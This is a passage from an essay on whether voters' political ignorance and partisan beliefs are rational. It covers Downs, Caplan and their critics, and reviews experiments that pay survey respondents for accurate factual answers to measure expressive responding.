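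The case of the minor parties is also less damaging to Downs than it seems. Voting for a major party takes no more effort than voting for a minor one, so even a one in a billion chance of affecting the result is reason enough if the voter gives up nothing by doing so. Studying the candidates takes hours, so it needs a much larger chance to justify it. These voters are a bigger problem for Caplan, because they do give something up. Someone who would love to vote Green but votes Democrat to keep a Republican out gives up a satisfying vote for a minute chance of a better result. If the pleasure of a belief easily outweighed so small a chance, the pleasure of voting for a favourite party should too. She may simply be following the advice not to waste her vote, without working out what it is worth. But then she may also follow other advice she learned as a child, such as to hear both sides before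 making up her mind.

### Whether people learn more when their votes count for more

If Downs is right, people should learn more about politics when they have more to gain from it. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* reports that voter ignorance remained widespread in 2000, when 537 votes in Florida decided the US presidential election. That year is a poor test of Downs's claim because voters could not know in advance how close the election would be, and even someone who did know had little more reason to study. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that the average vote in 2000 had about a 1 in 6 million chance of being decisive. That is ten times the chance in 2008, but for someone with $10,000 at stake, it raises the expected value of voting only from 0.02 cents to 0.2 cents.

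Benz and Stutzer (2002), in *Are Voters Better Informed When They Have a Larger Say in Politics?*, found that people in Switzerland and the European Union were better informed about politics where they had more say in it. For example, Denmark held a referendum in 1992 on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, and Germany did not. Danes knew more about the treaty than Germans did.

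The chance of casting the deciding vote is unlikely to be the reason, because one Danish vote among millions was still almost certain not to change the result. Benz, in *Vote or deliberation*, notes that the referendum gave Danes both more information and more reason to want it. They were discussing the treaty intensely and wanted "a reasoned opinion".

Voting in Brazil is optional at 16 and 17 and compulsory from 18, so students of almost the same age can face different rules. *A Test for the Rational Ignorance Hypothesis* (de Leon and Rizzi, 2013) used this to compare students at four high schools in and around São Paulo. It found that voting had no effect on how much students knew about politics or how much news they followed, and concluded that Downs was right. The result fits his theory, since making people vote does not make their votes more likely to be decisive. But it does not show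 that the students would have learned more if their votes had been more likely to be decisive. Bruce and Costa Lima report that other research on compulsory voting is mixed. In one laboratory experiment, people were more willing to pay for information when they could not abstain, but two other studies found no link between compulsory voting and knowledge.

The Danish case suggests that people learn about politics partly because they expect to talk about it. That gives them a reason to be informed that doesn't depend on their chance of deciding an election, but it may not make them fair. In Little and Nunnari's experiment, participants who knew which side they would argue for read in that side's favour. A voter who reads about a treaty to win an argument may likewise learn a lot about it and still read one-sidedly.

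## Whether it can be rational to hold irrational political beliefs

Len, a shop owner, likes to think that foreign goods are shoddy. He inspects imported chairs carefully before ordering them but votes for a tariff without looking into it. Caplan calls this rational irrationality, because Len enjoys the belief and loses almost nothing by voting on it. Several critics object to both the idea and Caplan's evidence. Some think it cannot be rational to hold an irrational belief, and others think that what Caplan describes is not irrational. If either group is right, people who use his theory to explain how their opponents vote have misdescribed those opponents.

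### Whether voters would have to believe what they know is false

Bennett and Friedman (2008), in *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance*, object that Caplan never makes clear what a voter like Len knows. If Len knows that the tariff would do harm and supports it because he enjoys doing so, he holds an opinion he doesn't think is correct, and they cannot see what that would mean. If he has no idea that it would do harm, he is mistaken, and nobody chooses to be mistaken. They think most voters are in this second position, and that these voters' ignorance is neither rational nor irrational.

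Friedman had already made the point with a story in *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), an essay for Cato Unbound, the libertarian Cato Institute's debate site. At a conference in honour of Peter Bauer, an economist who argued that foreign aid does great harm, participants wondered why Scandinavian countries still gave so much. One suggestion was that people there enjoyed favouring aid even though they knew it was disastrous. Friedman asked whether anyone had translated Bauer into Finnish, Norwegian or Swedish, implying that people there might simply not know his arguments.

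Caplan replied in 2008 that people often hold contradictory beliefs. It makes no sense to say "I believe this and I also believe the opposite", but it can be true to say this of somebody else. In his book, he gives the example of his students, who get angry when he tells them that pushing up wages increases unemployment. Yet none of them asks for a million dollars a year when applying for jobs. They seem to know that employers hire fewer people at higher wages, although they deny it in class.

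Caplan also denies that voters have to work out the truth before rejecting it. Drivers take out their keys, unlock the door and start the car without spelling out the steps, and he thinks voters respond to the consequences of error in the same tacit way. Len's rationality is on "standby", as Caplan puts it, so Len believes whatever he likes until he senses that a mistake would have serious consequences for him, and then he starts checking.

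Caplan's best answer is that there are many cases between a deliberate choice and a pure accident. A drunk driver who crashes did not mean to, but he chose to drink and then drove, knowing that drinking makes a crash more likely. Harsher penalties can prevent such crashes even though hardly anyone causes them on purpose. Caplan thinks people who refuse to listen to criticism because it upsets them also fall between choice and accident, and he accuses them of intellectual negligence.

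The comparison fits Len only if he has some idea that he is taking a risk. Caplan thinks every normal adult does, because everyone knows that children tend to adopt their parents' religion. Anyone who knows that upbringing shapes beliefs can study other views or be less sure of their own. But people with a bias blind spot can accept that upbringing shapes everybody else's beliefs without applying the point to themselves.

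Suppose nobody has ever told Len that a tariff can raise prices in the country that imposes it. Then Bennett and Friedman describe him correctly. Now suppose his sister imports lamps and has offered three times to show him what the last tariff did to her prices, but he changes the subject each time because the conversation annoys him. He still doesn't know that the new tariff would make him poorer, so he doesn't believe something he knows to be false. But he has kept himself from finding out, and Caplan can coherently call that irrational. Nobody can tell from a survey how many voters are like this, because Len would give the same answers whether he had avoided the evidence or never been offered it.

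The theory also seems to require voters to sense that a mistaken vote does them little harm. In *Rational Ignorance Can't Explain Voter Behavior* (2013), another essay for Cato Unbound, Friedman cites surveys in which 70% of voters called their own vote "really important" and 89% said that influencing government policy was an important reason for voting. He thinks this refutes even Downs's theory. Caplan had argued that people would pay a lot to vote if they really thought one vote made a big difference, but poll taxes, which people had to pay before they could vote, considerably reduced turnout.

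Neither argument is decisive. A voter may call her vote important because she regards voting as a duty, and poll taxes discouraged people who had little money to spare. Len may not need any opinion about his chance of deciding an election. Bad orders of chairs have cost him money, and no vote ever has, so he could have learned from experience to be careful about chairs and careless about tariffs. This makes Caplan's account easier to believe, but it makes Len's carelessness look more like a habit than a choice, which weakens the case for calling it rational.

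### Whether Len is irrational or only saving effort

Loren Lomasky, who developed the theory of expressive voting with Brennan, thinks "irrationality" is the wrong word. In *Swing and a myth* (2008), Lomasky distinguishes theoretical rationality, which concerns a person's beliefs, from practical rationality, which concerns her actions. These are close to epistemic and instrumental rationality. Improving one's beliefs takes time that one could use for other things, so a practically rational person will not put it above everything else. What Caplan diagnoses as irrationality may be rational ignorance, a sensible decision not to make an effort where it achieves little. In *Caplan's Republic* (2006), Lomasky had written that "this so-called irrationality makes good sense", because a single vote is so unlikely to change the result and elections give people a chance to express their attitudes.

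Lomasky and Caplan agree about much of what voters do, so their dispute is partly about a word. But Lomasky's defence does not answer Caplan's point that ignorance cannot explain how confident voters are. Suppose that what little Len knows about tariffs would justify being 55% sure that this one would help his town. Having better things to do than study tariffs is a good reason to stay at 55%, but Len is 95% sure. Admitting that he doesn't know would take no time, and he would lose only the pleasure of being certain. Lomasky could say that Len needs to feel certain to enjoy expressing his opinion, but that would concede Caplan's claim that people hold beliefs because they enjoy them.

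### Whether a belief can be worth having when the policy is not

Paulson (2023), in *The very idea of rational irrationality*, argues that Caplan's idea is incoherent even if voters respond only tacitly to how much an error would harm them. His argument starts from a puzzle about intentions in Kavka's (1983) *The Toxin Puzzle*, in which a billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money.

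Once you have been paid, you will have no reason to drink the toxin. You know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink it. Kavka concluded that you could not form the intention, and so could not win the money.

The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi describes a version of the toxin puzzle in which a scientist who can reliably detect intentions offers you $100 if you intend to jump from a third-storey window, whether or not you then do. The intention itself would not injure you, but accepting the offer seems foolish. Hieronymi credits the philosopher Niko Kolodny with the simple explanation that people who intend to jump usually do. If intending to jump gave you a 90% chance of jumping, and the fall were as bad for you as losing $50,000, you would be accepting an expected loss of $45,000 to gain $100.

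This explanation would fit Caplan's view, because people's political beliefs hardly ever bring about the policies they favour. Len's support for the tariff is very unlikely to bring it about, so supporting it does him almost no harm, and he has little reason to stop if he enjoys it.

Paulson rejects Kolodny's explanation because it treats people as machines that set themselves going and then wait to see what happens. On that view, it could be reasonable for someone to pursue an aim they think awful if they expected to fail but gain something along the way. He prefers Hieronymi's account, in which intending to jump means settling the question of whether to jump. Someone who has decided to jump deserves criticism for that decision even if she never reaches the window. The reasons for intending to jump are therefore the same as the reasons for jumping, and the two cannot be given separate cost-benefit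 analyses.

He applies this to voters as follows:

1. Caplan explains voters' beliefs by showing that it makes sense to hold them, given what voters want and how little one vote matters.
2. If it really makes sense, a fully rational voter who understood exactly what she was doing could do the same thing.
3. Believing that a policy is best, all things considered, commits a person to that policy, just as intending to jump commits her to jumping.
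4. So she cannot judge the belief by one set of costs and benefits and the policy by another. If the policy would be bad for her by her own standards, it is irrational to believe that it is best, however little the belief affects the election.
5. A voter who understood what she was doing could therefore not endorse it, and Caplan's explanation fails.

Caplan might object that Len, unlike the person at the window, has never found out that his belief is false. Paulson replies that this should make no difference on Caplan's own view. If being rational only means getting the most of what one wants, and Len wants the pleasure of the belief more than he wants the truth, then learning the truth gives him no reason to give up the belief. Caplan would have to say that a perfectly rational Len would keep believing in the tariff while knowing it was bad for him. Paulson thinks this is incoherent and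 that Len is simply mistaken. He allows that the time and effort it takes to study a policy help to explain such mistakes, as long as the mistakes are an unfortunate by-product of not studying and not something voters gain from.

Paulson does not rule out that practical reasons can favour a belief that goes against the evidence. For example, a patient with a serious disease may be likely to die, but have a considerably better chance if she believes she will recover. Her belief would be epistemically irrational but practically rational. Unlike a belief that a tariff is best, it does not concern what anyone should do, so it does not commit her to anything.

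Caplan can appeal to this exception. Len enjoys believing that foreign goods are shoddy, which is a claim about chairs and lamps. Like the patient's belief, it does not by itself commit him to any policy. If he then reasons from it that a tariff would be good for him, he is committed to a policy he thinks beneficial. Paulson's argument applies most directly to a voter who values the opinion that a policy is best, such as someone who supports welfare cuts in order to see himself as a rugged individualist. But many beliefs that partisans cherish are about facts, such as whether crime is rising or who is to blame for prices.

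The argument also depends on a disputed reading of the toxin puzzle. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller 2019) describes continuing disagreement among philosophers about what limits on intention the puzzle reveals. If Kolodny's explanation of the window case is correct, the comparison with voting fails, because intending to jump is dangerous only because a jump will probably follow.

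Even if Paulson is right, he has shown only what a fully rational voter could not do, and real voters may do it anyway. Caplan had already answered a similar objection from the political theorists Jon Elster and Hélène Landemore, who argued that nobody can consciously vote in order to feel like a good person, because the feeling depends on believing that one is voting for the benefit of others. Caplan replied that his predictions require only self-deception that responds to incentives. But he can't use this reply to show that self-deceiving voters are rational, which is the part of his theory Paulson disputes.

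### Whether voters' beliefs commit them to anything

Manor (2025), in *Rational irrationality: A conceptual defense*, accepts Paulson's verdicts on the window and the disease but argues that voting is more like the disease, partly because no single voter can enact a policy. Manor changes the window case so that jumping is impossible, for example because the window is in a spaceship on the moon or the person cannot move her legs. Believing that she should jump then no longer seems to commit her in the same way. Similarly, someone who thinks "I should build a house" ought to start making plans, but someone who thinks "we should build more housing" can do little except vote and argue.

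Paulson anticipated the point that governments, not individuals, enact policies. He imagined the scientist paying you to believe that we should all adopt a policy that would get us thrown out of a window, and thought accepting the offer would be just as irrational. Manor answers that this example makes a collective decision look like a simple physical act, when many people and institutions stand between a voter's opinion and a law.

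Paulson could also say that being unable to enact a policy is only an extreme case of being unlikely to affect it, and that likelihood doesn't matter. Manor replies with the case of a North Korean who adopts the party's opinions because independent thinking could lead to prison or death. If policy beliefs commit people no matter how little influence they have, this citizen is irrational, which is hard to accept. Paulson could not reply that the stakes are higher in North Korea, since offering more money does not make it easier to intend to drink the toxin.

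The example is strong, but it does not show that policy beliefs carry no commitment. A pensioner who thinks her country should invade its neighbour cannot order an invasion, but pointing this out would not answer her critics. If she took charge tomorrow, she would have to give the order or change her mind. Her belief commits her to a view of what the government should do, and other people can reasonably criticise that view.

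Manor's other reason concerns how people come to hold political beliefs, and it is more convincing. Anyone can see that jumping from a third-storey window is dangerous, so the person who takes the $100 has to contradict something she already knows. The effects of a tariff are much less obvious. Keeping out foreign goods seems to protect jobs, and it took economists such as Adam Smith and David Ricardo to explain why this is wrong. A voter who believes it contradicts nothing she knows. Manor draws on Herbert Simon, an economist who studied how people make decisions with limited time and mental capacity. A rational person with such limits cannot examine every belief thoroughly, so she should examine most closely those where mistakes would harm her most. On this view, Paulson is wrong to test Caplan's theory by imagining a voter who knows everything relevant.

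This defence is hard to reconcile with Caplan's own view that the basic truths of economics, including that trade benefits both sides, are obvious to any adult of normal intelligence who considers them calmly. If Caplan is right, Len is closer to the person at the window than Manor thinks, because a few minutes' calm thought would show him his mistake. If Manor is right that the truth takes long study to discover, Len looks more like the voters Bennett and Friedman describe, who are wrong because nobody has taught them economics. Caplan says his main arguments work either way, since people who had not studied economics could still admit that they did not know. That is true, but it means that they are irrational for being so sure, not for failing to see the answer.

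Manor tries to justify the certainty too, arguing that less demanding standards are appropriate where a mistake does little harm and people need strong conviction to enjoy a belief. Low stakes are a good reason for Len to leave a belief unchecked, but they don't make his evidence stronger, so they can't make 95% the right degree of confidence when it supports 55%.

### What these views imply about opposing voters

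Each view requires something different to be true of Len, and leads to a different verdict on him.

| View | What has to be true | Verdict on Len |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett and Friedman | He has met no good argument against the tariff and has not avoided any | Ignorant, and neither rational nor irrational |
| Lomasky | He is saving effort, or voting to express an attitude | Practically rational |
| Caplan | He has some sense, however dim, that his belief is unchecked and that being wrong would cost him little | Epistemically irrational but instrumentally rational |
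| Paulson | Believing that the tariff is best commits him to it, even though his vote will almost certainly not matter | Irrational by both standards |
| Manor | His commitment depends on what he can do, and finding the truth would take real effort | Instrumentally rational, by a standard that allows for limited time |

On Caplan's account, an opposing voter's careless belief may serve her own interests, but a critic can still blame her for it. Caplan compares voters with people who pollute the air. Polluting can be in a person's rational self-interest, but explaining why people do it does not excuse them for harming others. So the complaint is partly moral, because the voter was careless about a decision that affects millions of people. It also applies to a careless voter who happens to support the better policy.

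A critic who follows Paulson thinks the voter has made a mistake by her own standards, so showing her what the policy would do gives her a reason to change her mind. This view of opponents is more hopeful but less flattering, because it doesn't excuse the belief as one that served her well. But she may have made the mistake only because she reasonably chose not to spend her free time studying trade.

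Paulson's argument does not apply to a critic's belief that opposing voters are irrational, because that belief is not about which policy is best and so does not commit anyone to a policy. A partisan who enjoys holding it could therefore be rationally irrational even if Paulson is right about tariffs.

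## What happens when accurate answers pay

Caplan thinks Len, the shopkeeper, reasons more carefully about chairs than about tariffs because only mistakes about chairs lose him money. His theory implies that Len would think better about tariffs if he also lost something by being wrong about them. Researchers can test this indirectly by paying some people for correct answers to factual questions about politics and comparing them with people who aren't paid for accuracy. Payment usually brings Democrats' and Republicans' answers closer together. The money may make people think harder, as Caplan's theory suggests, or it may only stop them from giving answers they never believed.

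Political scientists call it expressive responding when people give a survey answer that supports their party but that they doubt or disbelieve. In a 2010 Harris poll, 45% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said that Barack Obama was born abroad. Some of those Republicans surely believed it, but others may have answered that way to express their opinion of Obama.

### Paying for correct answers and for "don't know"

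*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) begins with a model of how someone chooses a survey answer. A respondent values an answer for being honest, for making her party look good and for any money it earns her. Suppose Dana, a Democrat, has to say whether unemployment rose or fell under a Republican president, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it rose. In the model, the honesty value of an answer is the probability that it is true, so "rose" is worth 0.3 to her and "fell" 0.7. If criticising Republicans adds 0.5 to "rose", she will say that unemployment rose (0.8 against 0.7). If she can also earn a reward worth 1 for a correct answer, this adds an expected 0.3 to "rose" and 0.7 to "fell", so she will say that it fell (1.4 against 1.1).

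But if Dana has no idea what happened, even a large reward will not change her answer. Neither answer is more honest or more likely to earn the money, so she may as well choose the one that flatters Democrats. Researchers would have to pay her to admit that she doesn't know. A partisan gap that remains when people are paid for correct answers may therefore come from guesses rather than firm beliefs.

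Bullock and colleagues tested this with two experiments. In October 2008, 419 Democrats and Republicans took an online survey of 12 questions, with 20 seconds to answer each. Ten questions had political implications, such as how American casualties in Iraq had changed over the past year. The other two asked about obscure historical facts, to detect whether people were looking up answers. Some participants were told that each correct answer would enter them in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, which made an answer worth roughly 17 cents. The researchers scored every answer from 0 (most favourable to Republicans) to 1 (most favourable to Democrats). On the eight political questions that clearly divided the parties, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans was 0.118 without the prize and 0.053 with it, a fall of 55%.

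In 2012 they recruited 795 Democrats and Republicans through Amazon Mechanical Turk. One group received a flat fee. Another could earn between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. A third group had the same offer and could also earn between a fifth and a third of the payment for a correct answer by choosing "don't know".

| What earned money | Gap between the parties, as a share of the scale | Fall compared with the flat fee |
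|---|---|---|
| Taking part (flat fee) | 14.5% | – |
| Correct answers | 5.8% | 60% |
| Correct answers and "don't know" | 2.8% | about 80% |

If these averages held for a question about how unemployment changed under George W. Bush, Democrats and Republicans would be 0.9 percentage points apart when paid a flat fee, 0.4 if paid for correct answers, and 0.2 if also paid for answering "don't know".

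When participants could earn a few cents by answering "don't know", they chose it 48% of the time, giving up the chance of a larger payment. Bullock and colleagues (2015) conclude that Americans know little about politics but often recognise this. Their finding complicates Caplan's complaint that people who have barely looked into a subject are sure of their conclusions.

The 80% figure partly reflects how the researchers scored "don't know" answers, and it does not show that Democrats and Republicans came to agree on the facts. Every "don't know" got the same score whichever party the person supported, so each one narrowed the gap automatically. If 48% of the answers had moved to that score and the other 52% had stayed as far apart as they were with payment for correct answers alone, the gap would have been 52% of 5.8, or 3.0. The actual gap was 2.8. So people who still gave an answer were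 about as divided as before, and the gap narrowed further mainly because others stopped answering.

### Answering alone and voting in a group

In *Partisan bias and expressive voting* (2018), the economists Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews gave Democrats and Republicans multiple-choice questions about subjects such as climate change, immigration and police shootings. Every question had a correct answer. For example, one asked how much the average global temperature had changed, not whether the change mattered. Some participants earned a bonus if their own answer was right, which put them in the position of a voter whose ballot always decides the election. The others voted on the answer in small groups and earned the bonus if most of their group was right.

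In Nieman Lab's *Democrats and Republicans disagree about Covid-19 facts* (2020), the two economists report that voters gave more partisan answers than people who answered alone. People answering alone were also far more likely than voters to get a question right when the correct answer was awkward for their party. Since both groups faced the same questions, the difference suggests that many voters knew or suspected the right answer but preferred to support their side. Republicans did this more than Democrats, but different questions might have reversed that.

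Robbett and Matthews also offered some voters information about the questions. When it was free, partisan gaps were smaller and more answers were correct. When voters had to pay for it, they mostly chose to stay uninformed, as Downs would have predicted.

In the spring of 2020, the economists asked more than 600 Americans similar questions about Covid-19, this time in groups of nine. A vote is decisive only if the other eight members split four to four. If each of them is as likely to be right as wrong, this happens 27% of the time, so a $1 bonus would give each voter a 27-cent incentive to vote correctly. That is weaker than the incentive for someone answering alone, but about 16 million times stronger than the average voter's in the 2008 presidential election.

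One question was how many Covid-19 tests the United States had completed per million people, compared with about 3,000 in Italy. The correct answer was between 100 and 2,000. Among people voting in groups, 34.2% of Republicans and 14.2% of Democrats said that the United States had done at least as many tests per million people as Italy. Among people answering alone, who were solely responsible for their bonus, the figures were 33.7% and 12.6%, so the gap was no narrower. The pattern was similar for a question about the death rate. Robbett and Matthews concluded that Republicans and Democrats genuinely believed different things about the pandemic.

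They may be right, but under the model that Bullock and colleagues use, some of these answers could have been guesses. Few people in April 2020 can have known how many tests per million their country had done. A Republican with no idea would have lost nothing by choosing the answer that favoured Trump, whether she was voting or answering alone. Paying people for answering "don't know" might have shown how many were guessing.

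### When the stakes are a month's income

A bonus of a dollar may be too small to make anyone think hard. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested a much larger one with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Each student first worked on one kind of problem for no bonus, then on a different kind for a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) or 13,000 shillings ($130). The median student lived on between 10,000 and 12,000 shillings a month, so the larger bonus exceeded a month's income.

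The problems measured four well-known errors, including letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate (anchoring) and giving the quick but wrong answer on the Cognitive Reflection Test. A third appears in the Wason selection task, which asks people which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Many people don't check the card with an odd number, which would break the rule if it had a vowel on the back.

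The fourth error is base-rate neglect, which is ignoring how common something was to begin with. In one problem, 1% of women who have a screening test have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Students had to estimate the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Bayes' rule gives 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.095), or about 8%, but people usually give a much higher figure.

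Students offered a $1.30 bonus spent no longer on the problems than students offered none. Those offered $130 spent about 40% longer, but they did clearly better only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and that improvement was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Even with the $130 bonus, error rates were between 40% and 90%, depending on the problem. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 economists and Harvard students to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

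An incentive of $130 had surprisingly little effect in Nairobi, given that 10 cents an answer cut the partisan gap by more than half in the 2012 American experiment. The most likely explanation is that the Americans already had a better answer than the one they gave when unpaid, or knew that they did not know. The Kenyan students who got the cancer problem wrong had no better answer to give, and more effort helps only if a person knows how to solve the problem.

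None of the four errors is political, and the students had no side to favour, so the experiment does not show that money would fail to reduce myside bias. Maria could find the flaws in both studies, but she looks for them only in the one that goes against her. A large enough bonus might persuade her to look in the other one too. The students also had only one sitting and nobody to ask. Someone choosing a mortgage can take a month and consult an adviser, and high stakes outside a laboratory may help mostly by making people take more time and seek advice.

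### Whether people hide their beliefs or think again

Payment could reduce partisan gaps by encouraging people to report what they believe or to reason with less bias. Suppose Carl, a Republican, takes part in a survey under a Democratic president. He may think that the economy is growing but say that it is shrinking, to express his opinion of the president. Researchers call this misreporting, or partisan cheerleading. Alternatively, he may have no settled opinion until someone asks. He thinks of the price of petrol and what he dislikes about the president, but not of his sister, who found a job within a week, and decides that the economy is doing badly. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) uses the term congenial inference for this kind of biased reasoning, which takes place while someone answers a question. If Carl could earn a dollar for a correct answer, he might also consider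 his sister's experience.

The difference matters when judging Carl's rationality. If he is misreporting, his beliefs may fit the evidence, and only his survey answer is wrong. If he is making a congenial inference, his reasoning is biased, and it will probably be biased in the same way when he decides how to vote.

In a 2015 article on partisan bias in what people say about the economy, the political scientists Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna argued that partisans give answers that suit their party even when they have less flattering information or could easily work it out. They paid some participants for correct answers and simply asked others to be accurate, and paying worked no better than asking. Bullock's team also found no advantage for payment over a request, but payment worked considerably better in an experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues.

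If politely asking people for accurate answers can work as well as paying for them, accuracy may not depend on how much people lose by being wrong. They may need only a reminder that the question is about facts. This counts somewhat against Caplan's theory.

The clearest evidence of misreporting comes from a question that required no reasoning. After Trump claimed that his January 2017 inauguration had drawn a bigger crowd than Obama's, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the two crowds and asked which was larger. About 15% of Republicans chose the obviously smaller one, compared with 4% of Democrats. In Florida in 2020, when Republican politicians were attacking postal voting, researchers compared what registered voters said about how they usually voted with official records. A sizeable share of Republicans who usually voted by post claimed that they usually voted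 in person.

In another experiment, Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar let people choose which information to consult before answering. Payment reduced the partisan gap by about a third without changing which information people chose. If payment had made people reason more even-handedly, one might have expected them to choose different information. The result therefore makes misreporting a somewhat more likely explanation, though people who were paid could have read the same information more fairly.

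In a 2026 review, the political scientist Matthew Graham reanalysed data from 44 American studies of expressive responding, covering 242 questions. According to PoliSciData's summary, *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, the methods researchers used to discourage expressive responding shrank the gap between the parties by about a quarter on average, from roughly 19% of the answer scale to 14%. Paying for correct answers reduced the gap by about a third. The falls of 55% and 60% that Bullock and colleagues reported are therefore well above average. Expressive responding may account for more than a quarter of the gap, since some of the methods are probably too weak to stop all of it.

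Graham also found that expressive responding was no more common among strong partisans than among weak ones, or among more educated people than among less educated ones. The result for partisans is odd on either account, because someone who cares more about her party should enjoy cheering for it more and be more inclined to reason in its favour. Until researchers can explain this, nobody should assume that the most committed supporters of the other party are the ones who don't mean what they say.

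In Graham's data, Democrats' and Republicans' average answers were also strongly correlated across questions, at 0.81 even when researchers did nothing to discourage expressive responding and 0.86 when they did. Researchers mostly chose these questions because they expected the parties to disagree, so partisan bias seems to be a fairly small part of what people believe about political facts.

### Forecasting the economy after Trump's return

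In November 2024, when Trump won the election, Democrats rated the economy much more highly than Republicans did. By April 2025, the reverse was true. Many observers see such reversals as proof of expressive responding, because the economy cannot have improved for one party and worsened for the other so quickly.

In April and May 2025, Graham tested whether paying for accurate predictions narrows the partisan gap in economic expectations (Dolan, 2025, *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*). More than 2,800 Americans predicted economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet published, so they could not look up the answers. Some of them, chosen at random, could earn $2 for a correct prediction. Without the bonus, Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations. With it, the gap was 0.38,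 and the small fall could easily have been due to chance. On another measure, which recorded only whether people expected things to get better, stay the same or get worse, the gap did not change.

The bonus made people spend longer on the questions and made them more likely to look for information, but their predictions remained as partisan as before. It also made little difference to the thoughts participants wrote down before making their predictions. Graham concluded that the gap was mostly genuine, but accepted that the study could have missed a small effect.

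This is good evidence that people were not simply lying, but forecasts have the same weakness as the Covid-19 questions, because nobody knew what the figures would be. A Democrat who thought weak and strong growth were about equally likely could predict weak growth under Trump without lying or believing it strongly, and she would give up very little expected payment by doing so.

Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion at about the same time. They surveyed 1,000 Americans in September 2024 and 1,017 in late March 2025, about half of whom had also taken part in September. Participants forecast inflation over the coming year. A year later, some would receive a fixed $4 and others up to $10, depending on how close their forecast was.

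| Forecast of inflation | Democrats, September 2024 | Republicans, September 2024 | Democrats, March 2025 | Republicans, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no reward for accuracy | 2.1% | 7.3% | 14.9% | −1.6% |
| Average, reward for accuracy | 0.2% | 2.4% | 6.3% | −0.6% |
| Median, no reward for accuracy | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| Median, reward for accuracy | 1.9% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

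Rholes and Wabitsch compared the full range of Democrats' forecasts with the full range of Republicans' and found that the reward for accuracy reduced the difference by about 70%. They attribute most of the disagreement to "cheap talk", meaning answers people give because being wrong has no consequences for them.

The reward changed the medians less. In March 2025, the median Democrat expected inflation to be 3.2 points higher than the median Republican did, and the reward reduced this gap to 2.0 points. Most of the 70% therefore came from extreme forecasts, such as those that brought the Democrats' average to almost 15%. People may give such forecasts because they are angry with the president or because they are careless with percentages, and a reward could discourage both. Anger probably explains much of this, since the reward had the most effect on the party out of power, which was the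 Republicans in September and the Democrats in March.

It is hard to say why the two experiments' results differ so much. Graham paid only for correct predictions of figures about to appear, whereas Rholes and Wabitsch paid more for closer forecasts and asked about a whole year. The experiments also measured the gap differently. Both results are compatible with a minority of partisans giving wild answers when nothing is at stake, while most have a milder leaning that a few dollars do not remove.

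### What voters do when nobody pays them

Voters receive no bonus for getting the facts right, so their unpaid answers may be a better guide to how they vote. In the 2008 experiment, Bullock and colleagues asked people whom they planned to vote for. Among those with no chance of the prize, people whose factual answers were one standard deviation more favourable to Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely to plan to vote for Obama. Among those who could win it, the difference was 13 points. Bullock and colleagues infer that surveys exaggerate how much voters' beliefs about the facts shape their votes. This would happen if people chose their answers to support a party they already planned to vote for.

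Some commentators have called expressive responding "good news for democracy", because partisans who know the truth can act on it when it matters. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, doubt this because the wish to support one's side affects political behaviour as well as survey answers. Someone who says the 2020 election was stolen, without quite believing it, may still vote, donate and protest as if it had been. The voters in Robbett and Matthews's groups behaved this way when they supported their party's answer at the expense of their own bonus.

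Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025), in *Economic evaluations and partisan faultfinding*, used daily Gallup surveys from 2008 to 2018 and found that Americans' ratings of the national economy depended much more on whether their party held the presidency than their ratings of their own finances did. This resembles the difference between tariffs and chairs, but stakes may not be the reason. People know what is in their bank account but have to guess about the country, and a question about the country is more likely to make them think of the president.

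In his essay *The Myth of the Rational Voter: Experimental Edition*, Caplan discussed the experiments by Bullock and colleagues. He acknowledged that they never call anyone irrational and think they are testing whether partisans are sincere. This is a serious problem for his theory, which is about beliefs that people really hold but would give up if holding them harmed their interests. When partisans abandon an answer for 10 cents, they may never have believed it, which fits Brennan and Lomasky's theory of expressive voting better than Caplan's. When they do seem to believe it, as with Covid-19 or the economy in 2025, payment has changed little. The experiments support Caplan only to the extent that payment makes people reason more fairly, which researchers have found the hardest effect to demonstrate.

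The results fit Downs's theory better. Participants often admitted ignorance when doing so earned them money, and those voting in groups mostly declined to buy information that could have corrected them. But Downs and Caplan are both concerned with what people do over months, such as whether they read an unwelcome report or listen to a relative who imports goods. Participants in these experiments had only seconds or minutes. A fairer test would offer people a large sum for answering questions about tariffs correctly a month later, and record what they read, whom they asked and whether they changed their minds.

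## Whether a partisan's judgement of opponents can be objective

Researchers can pay voters to say what they really think about unemployment, but whoever judges how well those voters reasoned usually has a political side. Stanovich takes this as a reason to stop judging voters' rationality. At the end of his Quillette essay on Trump's voters, he writes that politics is "not the place to look for objective rightness or wrongness", and that any verdict on the rationality of voting assumes that it is.

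Stanovich gives two reasons for this. The first is that our judgements about politics are "uniquely susceptible to myside bias". The second is that nobody can rank people's goals. Someone who calls opponents irrational for their worldview claims to know which goals are irrational, and Stanovich says philosophers have never worked this out.

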